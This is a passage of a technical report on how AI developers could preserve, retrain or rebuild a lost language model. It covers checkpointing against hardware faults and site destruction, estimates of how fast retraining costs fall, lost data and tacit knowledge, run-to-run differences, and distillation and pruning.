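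Each model in the study trained entirely on one faulty server. In a large run, a single faulty server contributes only a small part of the gradient, which dilutes small errors but may not be enough to dilute huge ones.

Engineers can spot the worst errors when the loss jumps or a calculation returns something that is not a valid number. To find the others, the most reliable method is to repeat a calculation on another machine and check that the results match exactly, so the training program should be able to reproduce a step from its saved data and random state. Google also tested idle machines for such errors while it trained the first Gemini model.

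ByteDance finds a faulty machine by testing machines in groups. With 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, the system first repeats the training in six groups of four consecutive machines, such as 12 to 15. It then regroups the machines so that those in each group are six numbers apart, such as 1, 7, 13 and 19. If both example groups produce errors, machine 13 is at fault, because it is the only one in both. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty and that the error recurs during the test. Intermittent faults may not recur, and Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic tool finds only 70% of cases.

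Operators can also check the work continuously. Ma and colleagues suggest adding one replica that repeats the work of a different replica at each step. In a run with 100 replicas, this would take 1% more chips and check each replica about once every 100 steps. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) instead describes a method that looks for suspicious changes to the weights and recomputes the latest step after finding one. This limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights, but it would not catch small errors that look like normal training.

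Unnoticed errors are saved in the checkpoints. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) points out that Young's rule assumes operators notice a failure immediately. If a chip has been corrupting the weights for eight hours and the run saves every 19 minutes, about 25 checkpoints may be damaged. Checksums taken after the damage will not reveal it. A system that keeps only the last few steps in memory would have no clean copy left.

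Operators therefore also need older checkpoints. For K2-Horizon, returning to the latest checkpoint that the team kept permanently would usually mean repeating at most 1.1% of pre-training. If nobody knows when the errors began, the team may have to go back further, or test several checkpoints to find a good one. If the errors are small, continuing from the current weights may be better, since the experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest that most small errors do little harm.

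### If the whole site is lost

With these methods, a training run loses minutes when a machine fails, but losing the entire site can end the run. Wan and colleagues calculate how many spare machines they need by assuming that machines fail independently. The worst case they test is a failed network switch that takes out 32 machines at once. A power cut would erase every backup in the machines' memory. Copies on disks at the site would survive, but a fire or missile strike could destroy them too.

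Suppose that a site burns down on day 40 of a 54-day run. The loss depends on where the latest complete checkpoint is:

| Location of the latest checkpoint | Training lost |
|---|---|
| Only in memory or on disks at the site | 40 days |
| Distant storage that receives a copy every day | Half a day on average, plus the transfer time |
| Distant storage that receives a copy every two hours | One hour on average, plus the transfer time |
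| Chips at another site that train their own copy | Seconds or minutes |

Sending the 4.5 terabytes for K2-Horizon-375B over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about an hour, so a copy every two hours is feasible. A copy in the released file format would be a sixth of the size, but it would lose the optimizer state and some precision.

Young's rule also gives a rough idea of how often to send such copies. If each one stops the run for a minute and the site has a 1% chance of destruction per year, M is about 100 years and the best interval is about a week. In a war that destroys such a site once a month on average, the best interval is about five hours. These intervals minimise the average loss, so a developer who could not accept losing a week of training should copy more often, especially as sending a copy in the background hardly delays training.

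A checkpoint stored at a distant site preserves the training progress, but the developer still needs chips to finish the run. If it has another site with half as many chips, the remaining 14 days of training will take 28. If it has no other site, it has to wait for new hardware, possibly for months. If the run were spread equally over four sites, losing one would remove a quarter of the chips, and the remaining 14 days would take about 19.

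This would work only if the surviving sites held everything needed to continue, including the data and the central program that combines their results. The sites would also have to be far enough apart. Replicas in nearby buildings protect against a fire in one of them, but a regional blackout could stop them all. In a war, greater distance might not be enough either, as the strikes on Yandex showed. Google and Meta have shown that training can continue after machines fail, but neither has reported a large run that survived the destruction of a data centre.

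## Training a lost model again

If every copy of a finished model and every checkpoint from its training are lost, replacing it means training a new one, which takes computing power, data, a training recipe and people.

A shortage of computing power mainly slows training. By the rough estimate given earlier, training K2-Horizon-375B takes about 800 B200 chips for three months. A developer with 40 of these chips would need five years. With 20, the weights and optimizer state would not fit into the chips' memory.

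If the data is missing, the developer can use other text. The new model may be just as good on common subjects, but it will be weaker on whatever only the old data covered. If the recipe is missing, the developer has to find workable settings by experiment, which can cost more than the training run itself. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of models it released. If the people who trained the model are gone, the developer's ability to train it again depends on how much they wrote down.

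### How quickly the cost falls

Training methods improve, so the same level of ability gets cheaper to reach. Let C be the cost of the original run and r the factor by which better methods reduce the necessary computing power each year. Then

cost after t years = C / rᵗ

For a run that cost $100 million, the published estimates of r give very different results:

| Yearly gain r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
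|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | $63 million | $39 million | $15 million |
| 3 | $33 million | $11 million | $1.2 million |
| 6 | $17 million | $2.8 million | $77,000 |
| 16 | $6.3 million | $390,000 | $1,500 |
| 60 | $1.7 million | $28,000 | $8 |

The bottom right figure is absurd, because $8 rented a server with eight H100 chips for only 20 minutes at early 2026 prices. The highest rates come from about two and a half years of data, which doesn't justify extrapolating them over a much longer period.

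The formula assumes constant chip prices and covers only the final training run, not salaries or failed experiments. It also gives the cost of matching the old model, which few developers would want to do four years later if the same money could buy a much better one. The loss is most serious when the model is new, because a replacement then costs nearly as much as the original and takes nearly as long to train. With r = 6, a three-month run would take about two weeks on the same chips one year later.

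### Why the estimates of r differ

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing power needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition network had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, a 2024 study of pre-training from 2012 to 2023 estimated a fall of about 3-fold a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central estimate of 6. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

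capability = k × log(computing power) + b

where k is how much extra computing power helps and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, which share a recipe. With k known, they could work out how much of each year's progress the growth in computing power did not explain. This part raised b by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, and k averaged 0.168:

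r = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weakest part of the estimate is k, which is based on 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 models alone give r = 4, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give r = 20. With all the uncertainty included, r ranges from 1 (no gain) to 50.

Aaron Scher, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took 13 score levels on a combined index of ten benchmarks. For each level, he found the models that had reached it with less computing power than any model before them, and measured how fast the computing power needed fell. The median decline across the levels was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was almost 60-fold a year.

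Part of the gap arises because the two studies asked different questions. Ho and colleagues mainly asked how much methods had improved among the most capable models, while Scher asked how quickly other developers catch up to a level already reached. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is possible, often know roughly how the first developer reached it, and can train on text generated by existing models. Scher also included models known to be distilled, which Ho and colleagues left out.

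Some features of Scher's method also raise the estimate. At each level, it picks the model that used the least computing power, so if someone has underestimated a model's computing power, that model can set the trend. The estimate also rises if the first model to reach a level used more computing power than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one level, and a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less computing power, though nobody had improved training that much in a week. The yearly gain at that level is 30,000, and the trend stays very steep even without Grok 3.

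Newer models also generate long reasoning before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to inference. Scher compared two Chinese models released seven and a half months apart, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer one scored higher with about a tenth of the training, but it was more expensive to use because its answers took many more tokens. That trade might not suit an owner with little hardware left after a disaster.

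The disagreement is smaller than it looks from the headline numbers. When Ho and colleagues tried a method like Scher's in an appendix, they got a median of about 10, with results from 2 to 400. Scher's overall estimate, after allowing for other evidence, is 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. A critic who discussed Scher's method with him online thought it overstated the rate, but agreed that 3 was too low for catching up. Anson Ho's later personal guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, was about 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

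Scher's question fits the loss of a single model better, because the owner would be catching up and could use surviving models. If a disaster destroyed every comparable model, nobody could distil them or use them to write training text, so the lower estimates would be more realistic.

The same r may not apply to all models. Ho points out that an r of 10 would make DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, a million times as efficient as GPT-2, from 2019, although their designs are not that different. He suspects that better data accounts for much of the gain. He also cites experiments in which the advantage of a modern transformer over an LSTM, an older type of network, grew from 6-fold in a tiny run to 26-fold in one with 30 times the computing power. If this holds for larger runs, the computing power needed to replace a lost model falls faster for large models than for small ones.

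### Seven years of retraining GPT-2

Programmers have trained one old model to its original level again and again. OpenAI released GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion weights, in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI and led AI development at Tesla, first matched it with a program called llm.c, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. In January 2026 he did it for $73 with a newer program, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* records later improvements up to 4 March, and RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, lists a faster run ten days later:

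| Date | Hardware | Training time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 Google TPU v3 chips | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 24 hours | $672 |
| 29 January 2026 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 2.02 hours | $48 |
| 14 March 2026 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 1.65 hours | $40 |

The last cost assumes a server price of $24 an hour, the same as for the run before it. Over the whole period, the cost fell about 1,000-fold, or 2.7-fold a year. The target was GPT-2's result on one test for the 2024 run and its average over 22 tests for the 2026 runs, so the changes in cost from one run to the next are less reliable than the total change.

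Up to 2024, most of the saving came from cheaper hardware. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes about a 10-fold reduction to cheaper computing, 3-fold to needing fewer calculations, and the remaining 2.25-fold mostly to better use of the chips. On these figures, better methods alone would have cut the cost by about 1.5-fold a year, far less than the central estimates of Ho and colleagues and of Scher. But the records of the original run are poor, and the prices and training length could each be wrong by a factor of up to four.

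From July 2024 to March 2026, the training time fell almost 15-fold on the same type of chip. One change, switching to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset, cut the run from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

A related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, shows how much r depends on the period measured. Contestants train a smaller version of GPT-2 on fixed data until it predicts text to a set level of accuracy. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, 77 successive records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 5- to 6-fold speedup per year if one counts from the start of the contest in 2024. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* counts from 2019, because the starting program was still close to the original GPT-2, and gets 1.6-fold per year. Some of the tricks work only on models of that size, so the contest is a poor guide to the cost of replacing a large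 model.

### If research stops as well

The cost falls only while somebody is improving the methods. If research continues for s years after the original run and then ends, the formula becomes

cost = C / rˢ

however long the developer waits. Suppose that a $100 million model is two years old when a war destroys it, and r has been 6. Retraining it costs about $2.8 million. Two more years of research would have brought this down to $77,000, but without research it stays at $2.8 million, and it rises if chips become scarce.

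Losing computing power could slow research sharply even if all the researchers survived. A survey by a University of Chicago team, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and check. Researchers with only a few small machines might keep finding minor improvements but miss the major ones.

Losing knowledge can also raise the cost again. A developer that had the old recipe but none of the newer methods would pay roughly C again. If it had also lost the old recipe, it would pay more than C, because it would have to repeat the experiments too.

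### Training data that no longer exists

Developers sometimes delete training data and keep the model. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, partly on two collections of books called Books1 and Books2. They held 12 billion and 55 billion tokens, and each supplied 8% of the training mixture. The Authors Guild, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, said in court filings that the collections probably contained more than 100,000 published books.

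In a letter to the court that became public in 2024, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company had stopped using both collections of books in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 because it no longer needed them. They added that OpenAI still had the rest of GPT-3's training data, and that the two researchers who had assembled the books had left. If GPT-3's weights were lost, OpenAI could not repeat the original training run. It could surely train a model that scores better, as it has many times, but it would have to use different books.

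Legal settlements can require such deletions. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the downloaded files within 30 days of the final judgment, unless another legal duty required it to keep them. The settlement did not require it to destroy any models. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned them and thrown away the paper. The judge considered this lawful. The scans are the company's only copies of these books, though most of the titles must exist elsewhere.

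A court order of this kind removes data from one company, but data also disappears from the web as pages go offline. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of the web pages it had sampled from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Many sites that are still online now refuse programs that collect text for AI. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the sources of C4, a widely used collection of web text from 2019. It found that, over about a year, sites with at least 28% of the text from C4's most important sources had posted notices asking such programs not to collect anything they published. These notices are only requests, but a developer that respects them could not collect the same text again.

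Chatbots have written or edited many new web pages, so a developer who tried to rebuild a 2021 model from a fresh crawl would train it partly on the output of later models.

Old snapshots protect against all these changes. The non-profit Common Crawl has saved copies of large parts of the web since 2008, and many developers start from its files. Its own public copy is stored in an Amazon region in Virginia, so it depends on one company and one area. Others have copied parts of the archive, but the whole archive is several petabytes, which makes it much harder to duplicate than a weights file.

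The loss of ordinary web text probably matters least. The GPT-2 runs used newer public collections and reached the old level with less training. Karpathy's 2024 run used fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational pages, while the original may have processed about 100 billion tokens. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* cautions that OpenAI probably repeated the same text many times, which wastes computing power, so the newer text may not be three times as good.

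Material that never appeared on the web is harder to replace. The developer may hold the only copy of a hospital's records, a licensed archive, or the corrections that experts spent thousands of hours making to a model's answers. If those files are lost, the new model can match the old one on public tests and still fail at the work its users valued.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

People who build complicated things rely partly on knowledge that isn't in their documents, which sociologists call tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that even designing nuclear weapons depends on it. The basic physics is public, but designers told them that the work took years of practice alongside experienced colleagues, because calculations never settled every question and someone had to judge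 which simplifications were safe.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's historical evidence is that later countries did not build their first bomb quickly, although they knew it was possible. Britain took more than five years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test, compared with about three years for the wartime American project, even though some British scientists had worked on the American bomb. Britain was also short of money and materials after the war, so tacit knowledge explains only part of the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and the designers died without successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented. People could build them again, but the work would be more like inventing than copying.

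The United States later had this problem with one ingredient of its warheads, a secret material code-named Fogbank. A factory in Tennessee made it until 1989. When the government needed more for a refurbishment programme, it had few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, the difficulties cost $69 million and delayed the programme by at least a year.

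Even after engineers had rebuilt the process, the new material was sometimes bad. According to an account published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the old process had relied on an impurity in one of the raw materials, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so keeping a sample of the raw material would have helped more than keeping better records of what they knew.

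A training run could depend on something its engineers don't know about, such as a fault in a filter that happens to improve the data. DeepSeek's engineers already use two techniques to stabilise training without fully understanding why they work. Saving the files and programs themselves is therefore safer than saving a description of them.

A program can be restored from a well-kept archive without the people who originally worked on it. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, and for decades only imitations of it were in use. He died in 2008, and in 2021 researchers found a printout of the original program among his papers. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how Rupert Lane and colleagues typed in the code, wrote a few missing functions and got it running on a simulated computer of the period with its original operating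 system.

Lane and colleagues could restore ELIZA from a printout because a few hundred lines of rules contained nearly everything it could do. A language model's code contains almost none of its abilities, so getting an old training program to run would be only the first step in retraining the model. Old programs also need the software they ran on. The ELIZA restoration depended on hobbyists who had preserved an operating system from the 1960s, and a training program from 2026 may not run on the drivers and libraries of 2040.

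### How far published recipes replace the original team

After DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, outsiders tried to reproduce it from incomplete information. DeepSeek had published the weights and a description of the method, but not the training data or the full training code. Within days, other groups had reproduced the basic effect in small models on simple puzzles, but matching R1's results was harder.

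A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce one of DeepSeek's experiments in *DAPO* (2025). It started from the same 32-billion-weight model and applied the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek had published. The trained model scored 30 points on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 47 for DeepSeek's. The team suspected that DeepSeek's report left out important details, since others had run into similar trouble. It then made several changes to the method, such as skipping problems that the model always or never solved, because these teach it nothing. With all the changes, the score rose to 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

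Without the missing details, the score was at first more than a third lower, but specialists replaced them within about two months and eventually did better than the original. They were already experts in this kind of training and started with a strong model. Hugging Face's *Open R1* project, which set out to rebuild the missing parts in public, got its best-known early results by training smaller models on R1's own answers, a method that needs a surviving model.

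A team retraining a lost model has less to rediscover if it has the complete recipe. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs for its OLMo models, and K2-Horizon comes with the same kinds of material. The logs show newcomers what a healthy run looks like at each stage, which experienced engineers know from memory. The data files also preserve any accidental features that helped training, as a sample of Fogbank's raw material would have preserved its helpful impurity.

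These recipes still don't cover the largest models. By the earlier estimates, K2-Horizon-375B took about a quarter as much computing power to train as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A team with the K2-Horizon files could probably repeat that training run if it had enough chips and some experience with large clusters. A much larger run would bring failures that the files don't cover. Few outsiders have reason to pay to repeat a large run exactly while the weights are free to download, so the recipes remain largely untested for this purpose.

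### AI systems that write research code

AI agents, models that can edit and run programs by themselves, may further reduce the dependence on people. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tests them on the NanoGPT contest. In each of 19 tasks, an agent gets the program that set one record and has to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Some versions include a hint, which ranges from a short description to something like a research paper. The agents of 2025 struggled even with detailed hints.

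AI agents have improved since. As of April 2026, METR counted four recent contest records that contributors credited to AI agents. Agents also produced some of the latest gains on GPT-2. The last two entries on the nanochat leaderboard, which cut the training time from 2.02 hours to 1.65, are labeled "autoresearch". This is Karpathy's name for a program that lets an agent change the training code, run a short experiment and keep whatever helps.

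These conditions favour an agent, because an experiment takes minutes and a single number shows whether it worked. In a large training run, feedback may take weeks, and a wrong decision can waste millions of dollars. METR (2026) warned in a July post that agents may solve textbook problems well but be unable to improve the highly tuned methods of leading developers. Retraining a lost model is in one respect easier than improving those methods, because the aim is to repeat something that already worked. An agent with a complete recipe would mainly have to get old software running, watch for faults and compare the logs, and models already do much of this work.

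But agents need a surviving model to run on. If a developer loses only its own model, it can use a competitor's or an open one. If a disaster destroyed every capable model, people would have to train the first replacement without agents' help.

### Whether the new model would be the same

If only the weights are lost, the developer can repeat the run with the same data, code and settings. Training starts from random weights and processes the text in a random order. The new model will differ from the lost one unless the developer recorded both and can reproduce every calculation exactly.

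*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs to see how much language models differ when they are trained again. The runs covered five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten runs for each size. Only the starting weights and the order of the text changed between those ten runs. Models of the same size got similar scores on tests of science questions and common sense, and they learned at a similar pace. Simple programs that measured grammatical information inside the networks also found about the same amount in each.

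But the models often got different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for answers that agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

A kappa of 1 means that two models always give the same answer, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. Between runs, kappa was about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models pick the same option on 62.5% of the questions and differ on the other 37.5%, even if their average scores are identical.

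Small models often guess, and their guesses can easily differ from one training run to the next. Larger models answer more of the common questions correctly and so must agree on those, which means kappa could be much higher for a modern model. A retrained model would probably still differ from the old one on questions near the limit of its ability.

Two of the 50 runs also went noticeably wrong. Both trained models among the ten largest, and in both the loss jumped during training and the final scores were unusual for the model's size. A developer who can afford only one run has no others to compare it with, but could check its progress against a log of the lost model's training, if one survived.

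Models with nearly equal test scores can differ more widely on unfamiliar material. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned an older language model, BERT, 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random choices differed between runs. On ordinary test questions, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. All the versions started from the same pre-trained weights, so models retrained from scratch could differ even more.

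A developer would also rarely repeat the old training run exactly, because newer training methods cost less. These deliberate changes add to the random differences between runs. The new model may refuse different requests, write in a different style and make mistakes that users haven't learned to expect.

Differences between the retrained model and the lost one may not matter to a company that only wants contracts translated, but other users would have to redo much of their work. Adapters trained for the old model would not work with the new one, even if the weight matrices had the same dimensions, because the new weights store their abilities in a different arrangement. Prompts tuned for the old model might work less well, and its safety tests would provide little evidence about rare failures of the new one. Researchers who had studied the old model could not continue their experiments on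 it. An owner who has kept the old model's answers to a large and varied set of questions can at least check where the replacement behaves differently.

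## Rebuilding a capability from a surviving model or its outputs

If another capable model survives, a developer can use it to train a replacement for the lost one. In this process, called distillation, the surviving model is the teacher and the new one is the student. Even if no model survives, the developer can train a new one on saved answers from earlier models.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

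Ordinary training text shows only which word came next, whereas a teacher model's probabilities also show how plausible the other words were. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives an example from image recognition, where a network will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck but is far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot.

Most of these probabilities are tiny, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a setting T, the temperature:

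probability of a word = e^(z/T) ÷ (sum of e^(z/T) over all words)

Here z is the score the model gives the word. T is 1 in normal use, and a higher T brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the milk into the" and only three next words are possible. An untrained student gives each word a probability of one third.

| Next word | Teacher's score | Teacher's probability at T = 1 | Teacher's probability at T = 2 | Push from the T = 2 probabilities | Push from the single word "cup" |
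|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 4 | 87.9% | 70.5% | +37 | +67 |
| bowl | 2 | 11.9% | 25.9% | −7 | −33 |
| violin | −2 | 0.2% | 3.5% | −30 | −33 |

The last two columns give the target probability minus the student's, in percentage points. The first training step changes the student's scores in proportion to these differences. Training on a single written word lowers the scores for "bowl" and "violin" equally, while training on the teacher's probabilities lowers the score for "violin" four times as much as the score for "bowl".

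The full loss has two parts:

loss = (1 − w) × T² × (−sum of p × ln q) + w × (−ln q_correct)

- p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T. The first part is smallest when q equals p.
- q_correct is the student's probability, at T = 1, for the word that really came next. Without a known right answer, developers can leave this part out.
- w divides the weight between the two parts. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a small w.
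- A higher temperature shrinks the gradients of the first part by about T², and multiplying by T² makes up for this.

In a test on pictures of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when it learned from the correct answers alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities.

In another experiment, the researchers removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 98.6% of them after the researchers raised its general tendency to answer "3". They needed test pictures with known answers to find the right size for that increase. The student must have learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to pictures of other digits.

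Storing a teacher model's full probabilities takes a lot of space. K2-Horizon-375B has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, so at two bytes per probability, each position in a text needs about 500 kilobytes. The token itself takes about four bytes as text. Developers therefore usually compute the probabilities during training instead of storing them, so they need a working teacher.

### Learning from written answers alone

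If the developer has only the teacher's texts, they use ordinary fine-tuning, in which the student learns to predict each word of the teacher's answers. If the texts contain many similar sentences, the next word will be "cup" in about 88% of them and "bowl" in 12%. The student can still learn the probabilities this way, but it needs far more examples.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares this method with reinforcement learning. The team fine-tuned six smaller open models on 800,000 examples made with DeepSeek-R1. It also trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps:

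| Test | Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning alone | Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | DeepSeek-R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

A better reinforcement learning recipe might have narrowed the gap, but an improved one from ByteDance and Tsinghua University scored only 50 points on AIME with the same base model.

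Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used far fewer examples. They collected 59,000 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models generate reasoning and answers for them. They then discarded the questions that either of two Qwen models could solve and picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 1,000 examples raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Adding the word "Wait" each time the model would otherwise have stopped reasoning raised the score to 56.7%.

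The choice of examples mattered a lot. With 1,000 random examples the model scored 36.7%, and with all 59,000 it scored 53.3%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 50.0% and 53.3% is one problem.

Fine-tuning took 7 chip-hours on the 1,000 examples and 394 on all 59,000. At the rate of the larger run, DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would take about 5,300. Turning a base model into DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, including 101,000 for an experimental forerunner. Training the student avoids most of this computation, but only because the teacher has already been trained.

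### Correcting the student's own attempts

A student model trained only on the teacher's texts gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes, so its errors can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, as *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains. In on-policy distillation, the student instead writes the answers itself, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token.

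The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using both methods to train small models, first on the teacher's answers and then on the student's own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites the Qwen3 result that on-policy distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 chip-hours, whereas reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920. Reinforcement learning scores an answer as a whole, while a teacher gives feedback on every token. According to *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), a training step takes about as much computation in distillation as in reinforcement learning, so distillation saves computation mainly by needing fewer steps and shorter answers.

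By 2026 several developers were using on-policy distillation to combine specialised models. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging the abilities of twelve specialists, each with 250 billion weights, into one model. The specialists act as teachers and the combined model is the student. Only one teacher at a time has to be on the AI chips, and the others can be kept in ordinary memory. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same approach with seven specialists, but the student gets much less information from each, because the teacher returns only its probability for each token the student generates. A developer that lost a combined model but kept the specialists could repeat this step without retraining the specialists.

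The most capable surviving model isn't always the best teacher. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tried several teachers on a student with 1.7 billion weights, and the most capable one helped it least, apparently because its reasoning was too far from what the student could produce. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that small students can learn better from the shorter reasoning of smaller teachers. But in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, a teacher trained to keep its reasoning short produced a weaker student than an equally accurate teacher that wrote more. A developer with several surviving models should therefore test each as a teacher in a small trial.

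### Pruning a large model and distilling it

An owner may have the weights of a large model but too little hardware to run it every day. If it can borrow enough chips for a few weeks, it can make a smaller version. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, did this at Nvidia with a model of 15.6 billion weights:

1. They ran 1,024 sample texts through the model and measured how strongly each unit responded.
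2. They removed the units that responded least, which left 8.3 billion weights.
3. They trained the reduced model to match the probabilities of the original on 94 billion tokens.

The small model scored 63.8% on MMLU, compared with 66.6% for the original. An older Nvidia model of similar size, trained from scratch on 40 times as many tokens, scored 54.7%. That comparison flatters the method, because the older model also had older training data. The researchers therefore made models with about 4 billion weights in different ways, using the same amount of computation for the first three:

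| Starting point and training | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, ordinary training | 24.4% | 46.2% |
| Pruned from the original, ordinary training | 24.6% | 50.9% |
| Pruned from the original, distillation | 37.8% | 51.0% |
| Pruned from the 8-billion model, distillation | 42.5% | 52.0% |

At this budget, only the models trained with a teacher scored better than guessing on MMLU. The last row excludes the resources used to make the 8-billion-parameter model first.

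The team still had the original training data, but a rescuer might not. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), Nvidia researchers repeated the procedure on models from Meta and Mistral, whose training data they did not have. They used other data instead and briefly fine-tuned the teacher on it before distillation. The resulting models again performed well for their size.

### Bringing out an ability or transferring it

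Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples nearly doubled a model's score in competition mathematics, even though only 53.6% of the answers in those examples were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pre-training and that fine-tuning merely activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) treats this as established. The experiment doesn't prove it, but it does make it unlikely that the examples taught the model much mathematics.

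An ability that the base model lacks is harder to train. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, and their results on the AIME mathematics exam did not improve meaningfully. Another model with 7 billion weights, specialised in mathematics, did improve, so size is not the only factor.

The smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on the AIME mathematics exam, three times as much as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On GPQA, a set of science questions where guessing would give 25%, it scored 33.8%, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%. Distillation had taught it to reason at length about mathematics, but it seems to have lacked the scientific knowledge needed for GPQA.

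A developer can test whether training gives the student new facts or brings out something it already had by using examples from only half of the subjects. Newly transferred facts should help only with the subjects that the examples cover. If the student's scores improve as much in the other half, the training mostly brought out something it already had.

If a developer loses a model but an open base model survives, a few thousand good examples may restore much of the lost reasoning ability. Restoring specialist knowledge takes more material, either texts about the subject or a teacher model that can correctly answer a very large number of questions about it.

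### A weaker sister model

Developers often release models in families, so a smaller model may survive the loss of the largest one. Models in the same family usually split text into the same tokens, so the developer can train a replacement that uses those tokens to match the surviving model's probabilities directly. If the surviving model is from another family, the developer has to convert between two sets of tokens or train the replacement on written answers alone.

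In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, students learned quickly from weaker teachers but then stopped improving, particularly on hard problems. But a student can surpass its teacher. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that a student with 0.6 billion weights became better at a logic puzzle than its teacher with 8 billion. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model of about GPT-2's ability, and the fine-tuned model often performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

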